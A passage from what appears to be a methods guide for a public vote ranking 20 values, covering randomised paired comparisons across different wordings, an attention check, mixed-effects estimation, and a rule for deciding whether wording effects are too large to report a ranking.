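7. Give each participant 20 random pairs of values to compare. A computer picks the wording and the order, and a quotation from a supporter appears above each description.
8. Add one more comparison in which half of the participants see a deliberately slanted card. Leave it out of the count and use it to check that people are reading.
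9. Estimate the support for each value and the effect of wording with a mixed-effects model, then apply the reporting rule.
10. Publish the descriptions, the prompts and the votes by wording, and give the auditor the complete record.

The vote produces 10,000 comparisons. Each value appears in 1,000 of them, and each wording in about 250. That is enough to estimate roughly how large wording effects tend to be, but too few to measure the effect of a single wording precisely.

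The reporting rule uses σ, the standard deviation between the win rates of different values, and τ, the standard deviation between wordings of the same value, both after removing chance variation. If each value has k wordings, the share of pairs of values that would keep their order with a completely new set of wordings is about

½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π, where ρ = σ² ÷ (σ² + τ² ÷ k)

with the arcsine in radians. If this share is below 85%, the result is too dependent on wording to report as a ranking. The 85% is a judgement, and another organiser could defend 80% or 90%, as long as she chooses it before seeing any votes.

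Because the estimate of τ is rough, she should use the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. If the true value is 3 points, the upper end will be around 4. With four wordings per value, the rule then gives:

| Variation between values (σ) | Pairs that keep their order | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 89% | A ranking |
| 4 points | 80% | No ranking |

Even when a ranking passes, values with similar results should be listed as tied. If τ is 3 points, two win rates have to differ by about 6 points before she can be confident of their order. With only one wording per value, they would have to differ by about 9, and she couldn't estimate τ. In CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues found that people were almost equally likely to prefer either of two answers with similar scores, which offers some support for treating close results as ties.

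If the ranking fails, she should list the 20 values alphabetically, give each value's range of results across its four wordings, and say that the vote did not establish an order.
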